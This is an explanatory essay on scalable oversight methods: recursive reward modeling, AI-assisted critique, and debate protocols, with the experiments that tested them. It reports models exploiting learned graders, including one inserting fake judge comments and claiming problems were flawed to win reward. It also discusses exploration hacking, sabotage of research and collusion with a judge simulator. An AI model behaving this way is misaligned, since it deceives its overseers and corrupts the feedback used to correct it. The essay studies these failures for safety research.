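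Some evidence suggests that judging gets easier at each further level of evaluation. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) reports experiments with people and AI systems in which criticizing a critique was easier than writing it, and this held at further levels of critique. This supports the assumption that people can train the assistants, but doesn't establish how many of the assistants' mistakes would go unnoticed.

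Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI came close to running the full recursion in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021). They cut books into passages and had a version of the language model GPT-3 summarize each one. The model then summarized those summaries in groups of ten or so, and repeated this until it had a single summary of the book. Labelers compared pairs of summaries, a reward model learned their preferences, and reinforcement learning trained the summarizer on the reward model's scores. Labelers judged each summary only against the passage or summaries it was made from, so they did not have to read the books, which averaged over 100,000 words. Having people read whole books would have cost more than 50 times as much per judgment.

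For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated the summaries from 1 to 7. Slightly more than 5% of the best model's summaries got a 6 and more than 15% got a 5, but on average its summaries were much worse than those written by people. Whole-book summaries also got lower ratings than the summaries at any single step, because they contained errors from every level below.

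An error in summarizing *Pride and Prejudice* shows how this happens. In one passage, someone asks for the main character's hand for a dance, but the model, which saw only that passage, wrote that the request was for her hand in marriage. A labeler one level up sees this summary instead of the passage, so a higher-level summary that repeats the mistake looks perfect. Someone with access to the whole tree could trace the claim back to the novel, but labelers were not instructed to do this. More training at the lowest level usually improved ratings one level up, but training on the whole tree worked no better than training on one small branch of it.

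Chains of overseers do badly in other settings too. For a 400-point Elo gap, *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* calculates success rates of 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for the deception game Mafia, 10.0% for finding backdoors in code and 9.4% for a war game.

### Reward hacking and fresh feedback

Leike and colleagues anticipated much of the critique. They divide reward hacking into reward gaming, where the agent exploits an error in the reward function, and reward tampering, where it interferes with the process that computes the reward. They say an agent in a complex environment might learn to create inputs that trick the reward model. They consider whether developers can overcome reward gaming in practice to be one of the biggest open questions about the approach and possibly its greatest weakness.

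The main example of an agent exploiting a learned reward model comes from Atari games. Researchers trained a reward model on human feedback, froze it, and used it to train a new agent from scratch. In *Hero*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, the reward model's scores rose during training while the actual game scores collapsed. In *Hero*, learned rewards had otherwise matched the true score well. A reward model can evidently be accurate about ordinary play and still fail once an agent is trained to maximize its scores.

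The remedy with the most evidence behind it at the time was to keep collecting human feedback on the agent's current behavior. When the agent finds a loophole, the user sees the resulting behavior and rates it poorly, and the reward model learns from that rating. Leike and colleagues report that in early experiments without such feedback, agents learned to exploit the reward model. They also cite successes with learned rewards in grid worlds, Atari games and simulated movement, where a person could see fairly easily whether the agent was doing the task.

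They list other remedies as well:

- Users can rate hypothetical behavior before it occurs, although realistic hypothetical cases are hard to generate.
- An agent that plans ahead can evaluate future outcomes with its current reward model, which is the solution to Demski's easy problem of wireheading.
- Developers can block some actions outright. A penalty is weaker, because a larger reward later can make up for it.
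- Developers can train other agents to search for weaknesses in the reward model, then have users label what they find. This may require more labels than anyone can afford.

All of these measures except planning and blocking improve the grader, and Turner doubts that improving the grader can ever be enough. Continued feedback has one advantage over a grader that is merely more accurate. It changes the reward model as the agent searches, so no single version of the model has to withstand unlimited search.

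### FAR AI's ratings and the dispute over labels

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* considers what happens when a main system can exploit the helper models that train or check it. FAR AI rated several approaches by the main system's ability and incentive to exploit its helpers. It describes the ratings as subjective, and they come from reasoning about each approach rather than from measurements.

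| Approach | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive to exploit it | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Recursive reward modeling and debate | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation learning | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitative iterated amplification | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

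In recursive reward modeling, the incentive to exploit the helper is strong because the helper supplies the training signal, so training partly rewards exploiting it. As evidence that even very capable models remain exploitable, FAR AI cites its researchers' attack on KataGo, a Go program. They trained an opponent with less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, and this opponent won 97% of its games against a superhuman version of KataGo. Go programs train to withstand opponents, so one might have expected KataGo to be unusually hard to exploit.

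In online discussion of the argument, a skeptic replied that weak robustness makes training less efficient but not dangerous. The reward model only has to be right about outputs similar to those the agent produces now. If the agent finds an exploit, it will appear in the samples that people label, and the new labels will correct the reward model. An easily fooled reward model would just need new labels more often. The skeptic thought this also applied to recursive schemes and debate. Fooling a reward model also tends to produce useless output, which companies have a commercial reason to fix.

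A defender of FAR AI's argument largely accepted this for ordinary training on human feedback, but thought such training could require an enormous number of labels. If correcting one exploit teaches the reward model little about the next, people may have to correct most exploits individually. The number of labels needed might then grow exponentially, rather than linearly as it would if the reward model generalized well.

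A more serious objection to the recursive scheme is that people can correct only the exploits they recognize. Recursive reward modeling is meant for work that people can't judge unaided. An output that fools both the user and the assistants gets a good label, and training on that new label leads the reward model to reward it. Repeated labeling removes only the exploits that people notice, so an agent trained this way for long enough may end up with mostly unnoticed ones. The skeptic had set this case aside from the start by treating the robustness of human judges as a separate problem.

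The defender suggested that labelers might be able to say "I don't know" about outputs they can't assess, including deceptive ones, and that the scheme could then bring in more assistance for those outputs. Labelers would have to notice when they can't assess an output, which is easier than judging it correctly but still difficult.

The two also disagreed about how a temporary exploit affects the agent. The defender worried that rewarding bad behavior even temporarily could strengthen some part of the model that works against its trainers, and that later corrections might teach this part to hide instead of removing it. The skeptic didn't see why brief training on exploits would generalize this way. Whenever labels reveal an exploit, cautious developers could return the agent to an earlier saved version and retrain it with the corrected reward model. This would take more labels, but the final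 agent would never have received reward for an exploit that people later caught. Hubinger suggested something similar for amplification.

### Experiments with assisted judges

Whether assistants help people recognize flaws is partly an empirical question. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) reports an early test at OpenAI in which labelers looked for flaws in short summaries, some with the help of up to eight critiques written by a model. For one set of summaries, human writers had deliberately hidden a flaw and recorded what it was. Labelers with help found the hidden flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for those without. The writers considered 71% of the criticisms from labelers with help valid, and 73% from those without, so the labelers weren't simply accepting whatever the model suggested.

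These critics learned by imitating human critiques, and Saunders and colleagues did not know whether their more encouraging trends would continue if both the critic and the system it criticized were trained with reinforcement learning. They also found that models were better at recognizing a poor answer than at explaining what was wrong with it, and this gap did not shrink in larger models. An assistant may therefore have information about a flaw that the user never gets, which is again the problem of informed oversight.

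OpenAI's next critic, CriticGPT, did learn from a reward model. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and then to rate critiques of that code. They trained a reward model to predict the ratings and used it to train CriticGPT by reinforcement learning. Because the contractors knew what the inserted bugs were, they could tell whether a critique had missed something important. This helps guard against persuasive but empty critiques, but only for flaws that somebody can plant.

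Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases on code with naturally occurring errors, and it caught more inserted bugs than paid reviewers did. CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT training answers that a first labeler had called flawless. When it reported a problem, a second person agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second labelers gave such answers a substantially lower rating only 6% of the time.

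CriticGPT also invented bugs much more often than people did. Critiques that made more claims caught more real bugs but also reported more false ones. Contractors who worked with CriticGPT wrote more thorough critiques than those working alone and made fewer false claims than the model alone. McAleese and colleagues call this only the first step of recursive reward modeling. They did not train a programming model on the assisted judgments, which would have been expensive, and they warn that critics could introduce consistent new biases into the labels.

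More recent studies separate the cases where the assistant is right from those where it is wrong. The cases where it is wrong matter more for the critique, because an agent that trains against assisted judgments gets undeserved reward where the assistant's mistakes mislead the user. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people check the accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini, with different kinds of help from an AI fact-checker. They concentrated on 280 sentences the fact-checker was unsure about. Showing people the fact-checker's evidence, reasoning and verdict raised their accuracy from 71% to 86% when the verdict was correct, but made them significantly less accurate than people without help when it was wrong.

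Showing raters only search results and quoted evidence worked better. Their accuracy rose to 79% where the fact-checker was right and did not fall where it was wrong. When the fact-checker judged the sentences it was confident about and groups of people with this evidence judged the rest, overall accuracy was 91.3%, compared with 87.7% for the fact-checker alone. But once the raters had more practice, evidence no longer improved their accuracy on the difficult sentences, and showing them everything, including the fact-checker's confidence, lowered it.

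*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, found the same weakness on tasks closer to AI oversight, such as detecting lies and unsafe plans. It collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items. Groups of three people without help were right 62.5% of the time, about as often as Anthropic's model Sonnet at 65.3%. They made different mistakes, and on 12.7% of the items the people were right and Sonnet was wrong.

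This advantage was much smaller when people had assistance. In one version, Sonnet offered up to three possible answers with reasons, in random order. On questions that Sonnet got wrong by itself, the groups' accuracy was 36.7% without help and 20.6% with it. In another version, Gemini split each task into parts, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the person, which resembles how recursive reward modeling divides up an evaluation. Accuracy on Gemini's errors was 36.2% without this help and 21.8% with it, even though overall accuracy rose from 62.5% to 64.5%. On one set of factual questions, Gemini filled in 96% of the parts, so people were mostly reviewing its answers. Shi and colleagues caution that their comparisons don't establish that assistance caused the differences.

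People may not notice when this happens to them. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants completed programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes produced code with silent defects. Those who missed the defects were often highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others saw evidence of the defect but misread it. This weakens the hope that labelers will say "I don't know" when they should.

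Critics can also help models directly, without a person relaying the critique. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) reports that critiques from weaker models improved stronger ones, both while answering and during training. The weak critic did not have to solve the task or judge the whole answer, and even general advice on what to revise could help, although the quality of the critique mattered a great deal. The stronger model can act on a critique used as advice without having a score to maximize, but if developers turn the critic's opinion into a reward, they are again training the model to maximize a grader's score.

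## Debate in theory

In debate, two AIs compete for one judge's verdict, so if one wins by deceiving the judge, the other loses. An AI criticizing its opponent therefore has a stake in the outcome, whereas an assistant in recursive reward modeling loses nothing when it misses a flaw in the next agent's work. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the scheme in *AI safety via debate*, after coming across it while trying to understand iterated amplification better.

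### The game

Two AIs each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and developers can use the same network for both players to keep them evenly matched. Nobody assigns the players a side, so both may give the same answer and neither has to lie. After training, developers can use the opening answer without running the rest of the debate.

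Suppose a judge asks where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They go on until one of them can say nothing more to change the judge's mind. Alice may not switch to Hawaii halfway through, because that would concede that Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska.

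This rule keeps debates short. The full case for an answer is an enormous tree of points and counterpoints, but a debate follows only one path through it. If both players are strong and each chose the best available move, the end of that path is evidence about the whole tree. Similarly, an amateur who doesn't understand the moves in a game between two Go professionals can still learn from the final score which of them is better.

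People can't judge every training debate, so Irving and colleagues suggest training a reward model to predict human verdicts and using it to judge most debates. In practice, the grader would then be a model of a human judge, with the model's errors added to the human's.

### Narrowing a lie to one number

Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with counting prime numbers. There are six primes from 1 to 16, but suppose Alice claims there are seven. The rules require her to split her total between the two halves of the range. Bob picks the half where he thinks she is lying, she splits that half's count the same way, and so on.

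| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 16 | 7 | 6 |
| 9 to 16 | 3 | 2 |
| 13 to 16 | 2 | 1 |
| 15 to 16 | 1 | 0 |
| 15 | 1 | 0 |

The judge only has to check that the counts for the two halves add up to the total at each step and, at the end, that 15 is not prime. For a range of about a billion numbers, the debate would take 30 halvings, and the judge would still test only one number. If a total is false, the count for at least one half must also be false, so Alice can't avoid being caught by splitting the error between the halves, and her best move is to give the true count at the start.

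In the general result, a fast computer program replaces the human judge. Alone, the program can settle only problems it can solve itself. As in recursive reward modeling, it can settle harder problems when one AI proposes a solution and another objects to it, and each further turn lets it settle more. If the number of turns can grow as a fixed power of the question's length and both AIs play perfectly, the program can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Deciding who wins a game of Go with a limited number of turns is one such problem.

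The proof assumes that both debaters play perfectly, however much computation that takes, and that the judging program is the right one for the problem. The second assumption matters most for Turner's critique. Suppose the program classifies 15 as prime. Alice can claim seven primes, counting 15 as the extra one. Her other counts are true, so Bob has nothing else to attack, and she wins. If she gives the true count of six, Bob can steer the debate down to 15 and win. A single mistake by the judge anywhere in the range makes lying the winning strategy, because perfect players will find the mistake, much as Turner's actor finds the plan that its grader overrates most.

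### Two actors and one grader

Turner's charge can be restated for debate. Alice and Bob are rewarded for winning the judge's verdict, even if what they argue is false. If training makes them want that verdict, the judge faces two capable systems looking for ways to sway a judge, whereas the overseer of an approval-directed agent faces only one. Irving and colleagues concede that training a superhuman AI to be as convincing as possible sounds a lot like training it to deceive.

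The defense of debate is that each player also gains by exposing the other, whereas nobody gained by exposing evaluation-child's blackboard trick. This incentive depends on the game staying zero-sum. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both players when both seem honest, but decided that this would make things worse because the players could then agree on a consistent pair of lies. The incentive would also disappear if a player hacked the software so that both sides won forever.

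A zero-sum game gives Bob a reason to beat Alice, but he could also do that by telling a better lie. The defense therefore depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They regard the claim as empirical and think it may hold in some settings and fail in others.

A little arithmetic shows what the claim requires. Suppose Alice tells a lie that will win unless Bob exposes it. Bob finds the flaw with probability d, and the judge recognizes a correct exposure with probability j, so the lie wins with probability 1 − dj. If Alice tells the truth, Bob can only make a false accusation, which convinces the judge with probability f. Honesty then wins with probability 1 − f, and it is the better strategy when

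f < dj.

If d and j are both 0.9, honesty is the better strategy as long as false accusations succeed less than 81% of the time. If Bob finds only 5% of flaws and j stays at 0.9, the limit falls to 4.5%, and lying becomes the better strategy if the judge accepts 5% of false accusations. So Bob must be able to find flaws, and the judge must be able to tell real flaws from false accusations.

Turner warned against repairing an actor and grader design by adding more graders or a smarter grader, and he quotes a comparison to a toaster with a refrigerator inside it. The comparison seems to fit debate closely, since debate uses one system with a reason to fool the judge and another with a reason to stop the first. But Bob differs from a second judge, which would have blind spots of its own and no particular reason to look for Alice's tricks. Bob looks for them as hard as Alice looks for ways to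 deceive. Turner's estimates concern a grader that must withstand an actor by itself, and debate is an attempt to avoid needing such a grader.

Bob cannot protect the judge from a trick that works immediately. If some sentence made the judge favor whoever said it, both players would want to say it first. Irving and colleagues think it unlikely that one short sentence could do this. They would keep statements short so that an attack takes several, which gives the other player time to warn the judge. Small actions give an approval-directed agent the same kind of protection.

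When play is imperfect, a player who expects to lose may also try a misleading argument because it might work. Training could also cycle between honesty and lying. Once both players learn to be honest, they no longer meet lies and forget how to refute them, so when one starts lying again, it wins for a while.

### Flaws that neither side can find

Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano tested debate with human players and judges, and in 2020 they reported a problem they could not fix. According to *Debate update*, a dishonest debater can often build an argument that contains a fatal error without anyone, including that debater, knowing where it is. Barnes and Christiano call this kind of argument an obfuscated argument.

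Their simplest illustration concerns RSA-2048, a very large product of two primes, and assumes that neither debater can find those primes. The honest debater says that the number has prime factors and supports this with a primality test, a quick calculation that can show that a number is composite without revealing its factors. The dishonest debater says that it has none, and splits this into two claims, that it has no prime factor below some number X and that it has none above X. Both debaters know that at least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater can't say which without knowing something about the factors. Whichever claim the debate turns to next, the dishonest debater can split it again.

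After ten divisions there are 1,024 ranges, and the claim "no prime factor here" is true in all but one or two of them. An honest debater who has to guess will almost always challenge a true statement. In the prime-counting game, Bob could find the false half because the theorem assumes he has unlimited computing power. With realistic computing limits, d in the inequality above falls close to zero, and the central claim fails even if the judge never makes a mistake.

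Barnes and Christiano think a judge could learn to distrust arguments of this form, so they do not expect this example to defeat debate. They were more worried by the physics questions in their human debates, for which they could build obfuscated arguments that looked like honest ones. To build one, a debater chooses a subclaim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. The debater argues that the subclaim supports the answer, then defends the subclaim in the same way, and repeats this many times. Either the debater ends up defending something true, or the argument contains enough false assumptions to support a false conclusion.

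The judge can't reject arguments just for being long and intricate, since honest ones often are too. An expert may know the answer through intuition built up over many cases. To persuade a layperson, the expert has to replace that intuition with a long chain of elementary steps, and may be no better than the opponent at spotting an error in it. Whether or not the argument is honest, the judge sees a complicated argument that one debater calls sound and the other says contains a mistake somewhere.

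Every step the judge examines in an obfuscated argument may be true, so obfuscation doesn't require anyone to fool the judge with a clever input. A grader would also catch little by reading the debater's thoughts, since the debater doesn't know where the flaw is either. Training would reinforce this way of arguing because it wins.

### Writing the whole argument out

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids the problem by requiring Alice to write down her entire reasoning in steps that a person could check. Bob points to one step he considers wrong, and a person checks it. If the step is right, Alice wins.

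An honest player needs only slightly more computation than it takes to solve the problem, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments stays constant no matter how long the reasoning is. The paper also covers judgments that vary from person to person. In that version, Alice predicts how likely people are to say yes at each step, and Bob may challenge the prediction.

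Obfuscation fails here because Alice can't rely on a claim such as "no prime factor in this range" without writing out the checks behind it. The companion post *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives a more practical example, a review of research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. An AI following a plan for the review must decide whether each study has clear methodological flaws. A person could check any one decision, but checking all of them for every training example would take far too much work.

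The drawback is that the AI has to produce the whole transcript. If it solves a problem in 1,000 steps using patterns it has learned, and each step takes another 1,000 to justify to a person, it must write a million steps. Alice could instead write the 1,000 steps, let Bob choose one, and expand only that one, for 2,000 steps in all. But Bob may know that one of the thousand is wrong without knowing which, so obfuscated arguments would become a problem again.

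### Prover-estimator debate

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, June 2025) announced a protocol that keeps the saving without requiring Bob to find the flaw. He only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true. The full paper is *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025). Its July 2026 revision corrects an error in the main theorem that came from the definition of a stable argument. The corrected protocol works as follows.

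1. Alice, the prover, says whether the original claim is true. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that it is. Alice gets a small reward that is larger on average the more closely Bob's estimate agrees with her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right, and divides the claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
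4. The protocol works out what these probabilities imply for the claim and compares the result with Bob's earlier estimate. If the two differ in the direction Alice predicted, she gains in proportion to the difference and Bob loses the same amount. If they differ in the other direction, she loses. If she said the estimate was about right, nobody gains.
5. Alice chooses one subclaim to pursue, and the players repeat steps 2 to 4 with it. The stakes rise each round.
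6. In the last round, human judgment settles the remaining claim directly, and the protocol scores Bob's estimate against it.

Suppose Alice obfuscates by dividing a false claim into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither player knows which. In the older game Bob had to choose one and would be wrong nine times out of ten. Now he says that each subclaim is 90% likely to be true and that they are not all true. Alice picks one and says that 90% is too low. If the subclaim is true, Bob's estimate is 0.1 too low and she gains 0.1. If it is false, his estimate is 0.9 too high and she loses 0.9. Her average gain is

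0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

Alice could gain only if she knew something about the subclaims that isn't reflected in Bob's probabilities. The paper's main technical step is to prove that there is always a Bob whose probabilities Alice can't, on average, distinguish from the true answers, and who needs only a limited amount of computation beyond hers.

#### What the theorem guarantees

The guarantee has two parts. Let d now be the number of rounds between the opening estimates and the final human check, and let ρ measure how fragile Alice's argument is. If she answers honestly and knows the answers to all her subclaims, she earns on average at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, whatever Bob does. And whatever strategy she adopts, some Bob can hold her average reward to at most

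(share of questions she answers correctly) / ρᵈ⁺¹ + η,

where Bob can make η smaller by computing more. An Alice who is right half the time can therefore count on only about half the reward of one who is always right.

An argument is ρ-stable, where ρ is its fragility, if the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong whenever each subclaim's answer has at most a probability ε of being wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies support. If 40 of 60 studies are favorable, someone would have to overturn 10 of those 40, or a quarter, to remove the majority, so ρ is 4. By contrast, a proof with 100 steps that must all be correct has a ρ of 100, because a 1% chance of error in each step can make the conclusion certain to be wrong.

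Fragile arguments fail even when they are correct. Suppose Alice's conclusion depends on ten subclaims, all of them true. A dishonest Bob can again say that each is 90% likely and that one is false. His probabilities are consistent with his lie about the conclusion, and Alice gains only 0.1 by challenging any subclaim. He can do the same in the next round, which leaves her only 0.01 to gain. The protocol therefore needs stability to reward correct arguments, but not to reject false ones.

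Barnes praised the technical work but, in a comment on the announcement, wrote that the protocol doesn't solve the examples in her 2020 post. She had always thought the difficulty was telling honest arguments from obfuscated ones. A judge who ignores every argument that might be obfuscated is already safe, but can't learn much. Brown-Cohen and Irving had acknowledged that they don't know whether most questions have stable arguments. They can show that such arguments exist when there is enough independent evidence, but somebody then has to judge whether the evidence is independent.

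#### From the theorem to training

The proof constructs a good Bob by repeatedly correcting his probabilities against the true answers, which nobody has in the cases that matter. It shows that such a Bob exists, but ordinary training would have to find him some other way. His computation is modest only if Alice divides each claim into very few subclaims. The bound on it contains the factor 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of subclaims. This factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten.

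In the comments on the announcement, Irving added that Bob must know what Alice knows, for instance because they are copies of one model or because Bob can see her thoughts. A stronger Alice could steer the argument in ways Bob can't defend against.

The guarantee also concerns averages over many questions. It gives Alice an incentive to be right nearly always, but it doesn't ensure that the judge will recognize the right answer in any particular debate. Turner worries about an actor that finds the rare case where the grader is badly wrong, and a low average error rate doesn't rule out such cases.

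### How little the judge has to read

Debaters have fewer opportunities to mislead or manipulate a judge who has to read less of the debate. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (February 2026), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues calculated the minimum number of bits, or yes-or-no symbols, that the judge must inspect to decide a debate correctly.

Suppose the answer comes from a circuit, a network of simple logical operations called gates. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob either accepts her work or gives the address of one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the address, the output of that gate and its two inputs. For a circuit with s gates this takes at most

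log₂ s + 3

bits. With about a million gates the address takes 20 bits, so the judge reads 23. With about a billion gates the judge reads 33.

The same method works on the judge's reasoning. Alice writes out every step the judge would have taken, and Bob points to one that is wrong. For any problem that an efficient debate can settle, the judge then needs to read only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length. No method can do much better, because an answer that depends on all n bits of a question requires reading at least log₂ n bits.

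A judge who reads 23 bits can receive only about 8 million different inputs, few enough that developers could test every one in advance. This is an extreme version of Christiano's idea of showing each person only small pieces. But the calculation assumes that the debaters are all-powerful and that the judge already knows how the circuit is wired. A person judging an argument in ordinary language has to read at least a sentence, and usually some context. That allows far too many possible inputs to test, and the person can misunderstand the sentence.

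### Conditions outside the theorems

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. This one covers an AI that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by faking results. The developer would have to show that training has taught the AI to play the debate game well, that playing well means being mostly correct, that the AI stays mostly correct once in use, and that its remaining mistakes can't add up to a disaster.

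The theorems mainly concern whether playing well means being correct. To show that training reached good play, the developer must rule out exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a strategy so that training can't reinforce it. For example, Bob might avoid a strong counterargument because he doesn't want people to learn about it. Buhl and colleagues suggest, among other checks, training Bob further while keeping Alice fixed. If Alice's reward hardly falls, she was probably already playing well. But they say nobody yet knows how to get robust guarantees of this kind. Even without exploration hacking, training could settle on mediocre play.

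They expect sound human judgment to be one of the hardest conditions to meet. Systematic mistakes won't average out over many debates, as random ones should. In their plan a model simulates the human judge, so the developer has to show that people judge accurately enough and that the model simulates them faithfully. A capable simulator might misrepresent people on purpose, perhaps in collusion with the debaters. The developer can compare human verdicts with known answers in a field like mathematics, but people may judge worse where nobody can check the answer.

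A reader of the 2025 announcement showed how a bias could decide a prover-estimator debate. Suppose people rate cheerful claims as probable and gloomy ones as improbable, regardless of the facts. Alice, the prover, writes the subclaims and chooses which to pursue, so she can force Bob, the estimator, to either disagree with the judge or contradict himself. Irving agreed that systematic bias can break the scheme and called it a big issue.

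Step-by-step argument also has limits. A researcher's sense of which experiment is promising may be correct but impossible to defend this way. A false conclusion can look well supported if a word changes meaning between subclaims, and a judge who sees only the last subclaim won't notice the change. Some debate protocols catch this by questioning a copy of the debater about its earlier statements, but prover-estimator debate does not.

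Even with all this in place, the AI will make some mistakes, and Buhl and colleagues assume that each is as harmful as the AI can make it. They therefore restrict their case to low-stakes use, where harm requires many bad actions. The AI works in an offline data center for about 12 hours and sends out a research paper that must pass repeated debates, then the developers reset the data center. Debate-based training continues throughout. If the AI takes 10,000 actions in a session and 0.1% of them are bad, about ten are bad, and the developer must show that sabotage would take many more. If one bad action could cause a catastrophe, the argument fails. Buhl and colleagues conclude that the case is not strong with current techniques.

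Turner's critique raises a problem for the requirement that training explore enough. The theorems assume that debaters find the best available moves, but if the judge has a blind spot, the best move may be to exploit it. More exploration therefore makes debate safer only if the judge is already reliable. Buhl and colleagues accept that it doesn't necessarily help if the reward is bad.

Debate theory answers the charge that two actors with a reason to fool one grader must be worse than one. Under stated conditions, competition between the debaters makes lying about a long argument a losing strategy, and prover-estimator debate extends this result to lies whose flaw nobody can locate. But the doubly-efficient and prover-estimator theorems define the correct answer as whatever a complete chain of human judgments would support. If people would systematically approve a bad step, a debater who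 exploits that mistake therefore counts as having answered correctly.

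## Debate as a training method

Reinforcement learning against an imperfect judge may not produce the strong players that the theorems about debate assume. Guan and Hou tried prover-estimator debate with a very small language model (*When Debate Fails*, 2026), and the players exploited the estimator's weaknesses or stopped producing informative arguments.

Most earlier experiments used untrained debaters and tested only whether a debate helps a judge. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes a typical set-up, in which the debaters have read a short story that the judge hasn't and can show the judge verified quotations from it. Debate often helped under these conditions. In 2024, however, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that it helped much less reliably when the judge could see everything the debaters saw, so part of the benefit probably came from the quotations.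 In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a model to debate by having it play against itself, and the judge became more accurate. But they also hid the story from the judge and told each debater which answer to defend, so their experiment couldn't show whether debate teaches a model to answer correctly.

### Competition mathematics with a weaker judge

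*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest test of that question so far. The team, again at Google DeepMind and including Rohin Shah, trained a language model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a language model acts as judge and supplies the reward. The judge here was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed throughout training and could solve 66.7% of the held-out problems by itself. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so for most of the run a weaker model was grading a stronger one.

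In the version without debate, Alice writes a solution and the judge decides whether her final answer is right. In the debate version, Bob first reads her solution and criticizes it. One network learns both roles, and each player can reason privately before writing. The judge votes eight times. If r is the share of votes for Alice, then

Alice's reward = r and Bob's reward = 1 − r.

If Alice gets six votes, for example, her reward is 0.75 and Bob's is 0.25. The game is constant-sum because the rewards always add up to 1, so one player's gain is still the other's loss, as in the original zero-sum proposal.

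In both versions, the researchers used the correct answers only to measure the effect of training. In a third version, they rewarded Alice for matching the correct answer, which gave them an approximate ceiling on performance.

They measured the judge's quality with the Matthews correlation coefficient. Let TP be the number of correct answers the judge accepts, FN the correct ones it rejects, TN the wrong ones it rejects and FP the wrong ones it accepts. The coefficient is

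(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

The Matthews correlation coefficient equals 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are correct, and the judge accepts 60 of those and rejects 20 of the 30 wrong ones. It is right 80% of the time and has a coefficient of 0.52. Now suppose Alice learns to persuade the judge, so that it accepts 68 of the correct answers but rejects only 5 of the wrong ones. It is still right 73% of the time, but its coefficient has dropped to 0.25. Kenton and colleagues count a decline in the coefficient during training as reward hacking.

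### What the critic changed

| Source of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| The judge alone | 72.6% | Accuracy falls while reward keeps rising |
| The judge, after reading Bob's critique | 74.7% | Accuracy holds |
| Correct answers | 77.3% | Accuracy levels off |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge's unaided answers and the correct answers. The judge's coefficient declined steadily without Bob but stayed stable for much longer with him.

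When trained with only the judge, Alice learned to insert fake comments from the judge or an opponent into her solutions. About 90% of her solutions contained them 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. She also adopted an authoritative tone, skipped steps and claimed that problems were flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. In the debate runs, Alice did not develop most of these habits, although she still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed.

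This is roughly what Turner's argument implies for an actor that trains long enough against a fixed grader. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest that strong optimization against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find and exploit its flaws unless something in the training prevents this. Turner has a similar view of graders, but Brown-Cohen and Kenton think an opponent can prevent the exploitation. The exploits don't prove that Alice wanted the judge's approval.

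Another result helps explain why the exploits spread so thoroughly. When the researchers rewarded Alice for correct answers, her reward was much higher on the training problems than on new ones. When a judge supplied the reward, this gap was smaller, and it widened less when the researchers cut the training set to a fifth of its size. A trick that fools the judge probably works on almost any problem, while a piece of mathematics helps with only some. Alice could therefore learn a trick from a few problems on which the judge is easy to fool and then use it everywhere.

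Debate's higher peak accuracy is the less certain of the two main findings. It is based on four debate runs, three runs with the judge alone and one with correct answers. Kenton and colleagues calculate a probability of 99.87% that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at one problem as independent. They consider the stability after the peak more important in practice. A developer who lacks the answers can't see when accuracy starts to fall and so can't stop training at the best moment.

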